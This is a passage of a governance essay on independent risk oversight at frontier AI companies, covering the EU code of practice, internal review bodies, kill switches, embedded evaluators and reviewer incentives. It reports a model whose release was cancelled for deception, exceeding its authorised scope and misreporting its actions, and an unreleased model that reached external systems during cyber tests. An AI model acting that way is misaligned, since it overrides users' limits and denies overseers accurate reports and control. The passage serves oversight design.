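The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice gives them one way to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility much as Schuett does. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's management of systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The executives who run research and products are responsible for managing those risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their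 work, and a head of internal audit or someone similar gives the board assurance.

The executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research or product development. This is stricter than the European trading rules, which mainly concern whether the person monitoring ranks below the trader. Companies must also give monitoring executives enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power could prove important because an AI reviewer needs a lot of it to read millions of transcripts.

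But the code's measure on responsibilities does not require the monitoring executive to have the power to stop a release or a running system. A company whose chief risk officer only advises could still comply.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents also do little to encourage fast detection. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. If monitoring takes seven months to find a break-in, as happened in one of Anthropic's cases, the five days start only then.

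### Review bodies at the leading companies

OpenAI's main review body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. According to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group can therefore object to a release but cannot stop one by itself. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, compares AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

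A veto would give the reviewers more power but wouldn't make them independent, because a member who also runs a product team would still be judging their own work.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the revision of the framework in August. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team that month and moved the work into other groups, according to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, citing the Financial Times. The team tested whether OpenAI's models could help with a biological or cyber attack, and in 2023 Schuett had named it as a notable exception to the lack of dedicated risk staff at research laboratories. The tests may continue unchanged, but the people who run them now belong to groups with other goals.

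Anthropic has an alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to show how the company's methods for making models safe could fail. This is close to a second line's duty to challenge, but a mandate to find faults does not by itself include the power to block a release. Gomez and colleagues report that Anthropic had METR, the outside evaluator, review its assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Schuett reports that Anthropic's directors had to approve changes to its safety policy, and that a separate trust could elect and remove some of them.

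Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett describes as mostly concerned with the company's ethical principles. Google DeepMind's written safety framework has since expanded to cover manipulation and misalignment, according to the Future of Life Institute.

All three companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies that set them. A threshold resembles a limit that risk staff set in advance, but software can measure a $2 million position far more easily than a model's ability to help build a weapon. People have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it matters whether those people want to release the model.

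### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised scope and a test of reporting what it had done.

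This gate held even though that was expensive for OpenAI, which had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a flawed risk model under similar commercial pressure. The two tests were also well chosen, because an agent that exceeds its scope strains every other limit, and a reviewer can't use an agent's account of its actions if the agent misreports them.

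The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI's reviewers are independent. The company's framework leaves the final decision to its leaders, so the cancellation shows that the leaders were willing to accept a bad result this time. Only a release that reviewers stopped against the leaders' wishes would show that the reviewers have the power to do so.

Cancelling a model's release also doesn't necessarily stop employees from using it. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as at release, which requires different controls.

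### Stopping an agent that is already at work

In a serious incident during internal cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that the company can halt important work, but it came after the model had reached those systems.

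OpenAI has since described controls that act earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Training would pause partway through, and an independent reviewer could examine the evidence before it resumed. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

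In November it also announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts training if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

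That is fast, but the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction. If an agent took one harmful action a second and nobody noticed for an hour, cutting the 35 seconds to zero would prevent only about 1% of the harm. The automatic halt is more useful where it applies, because it works without anyone noticing the problem, but it covers only one kind of event, which someone had to foresee.

For agents working inside a company, OpenAI has something like a kill switch and is developing something like a gate. Whether they amount to a second line depends on who controls them. A risk officer should be able to stop a research agent without the research team's consent, and the team should need the officer's consent to restart it.

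Companies could also treat internal use as a release. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess a model's risks before giving it to many of its own staff. An agent might start with read-only access to a few files and need separate approval before it could change code or send messages. GPT-6.1 Astra's two poor results would have been just as relevant to a decision about internal use.

Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A research team could use that capacity to train models, so it has a strong reason to ask for less monitoring. The second line should have to approve any reduction, just as a bank's risk staff should approve a higher alert threshold.

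### Outside evaluators in the laboratory

Some of the people who challenge an AI company could come from outside it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents like OpenAI's, which arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Outside evaluators can examine those procedures only by working within the company.

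*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training.

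OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

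Critics object that the pilot offers less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Apollo has at least secured the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell which areas it checked and which it could not access.

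Six people also cannot read many transcripts. At three minutes each, they would together get through about 82,000 in 85 eight-hour working days, while Anthropic's search after its own incidents covered 481 million. The evaluators would do better to test the company's monitoring with planted incidents.

A company that invites evaluators can decline to invite them back. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help. Knight Capital's consultant had stronger protection, because the regulator had to approve any dismissal. Amodei's law could provide similar protection if the government, rather than the laboratory, chose the evaluators and received their findings.

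Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, since a large laboratory can more easily pay for evaluators and absorb delays than a new competitor can. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by covering only the most capable models. The lead drafters of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies.

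### Skill, pay and evidence

Few people can challenge the builders of an advanced model unless they have built one. Schuett found few candidates with experience in both AI and auditing, and recommends training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues propose bringing in outside specialists and making former developers wait before reviewing controls they helped design.

The shortage of experts is worse for some tasks than others. Deciding whether a test measures deception takes deep technical knowledge. Checking whether an agent can send email without permission, or whether the off switch works at night, mostly takes persistence and access. A company could start its second line with these simpler checks and save its few experts for the harder ones.

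Reviewers' pay is harder to fix because many AI companies pay staff partly in shares. A risk officer with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 by recommending a delay that cut the share price by 5%. Paying reviewers in cash would remove that loss, and requiring a board committee to approve their dismissal would protect them from angry managers. Even with both measures, a reviewer's next job may well be at another AI company. The EU code lists incentives and independence among its signs of a healthy risk culture, but does not specify how staff should be paid.

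There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces harm, even outside AI. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions could be wrong. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, which does not measure harm to the public.

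Schuett replies that a lack of studies does not show that the model fails, and that companies should focus on implementing it well. That is fair, but companies won't know whether they have implemented it well without a way to measure the results.

Schuett also considers randomised trials of such arrangements infeasible. Trials that randomise whole companies probably are, but an AI company could randomly assign half of its agents' tasks to second-line review and compare how often agents in each group exceeded their permissions. If 1% of tasks normally led to a violation and review halved that rate, about 4,700 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with thousands of agents could run that many tasks quickly.

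The people counting violations should not know which tasks had a review, because reviewers would otherwise find more violations simply by looking harder. A trial like this could show whether second-line review reduces common faults, but not whether it prevents catastrophes, which are too rare to count this way.
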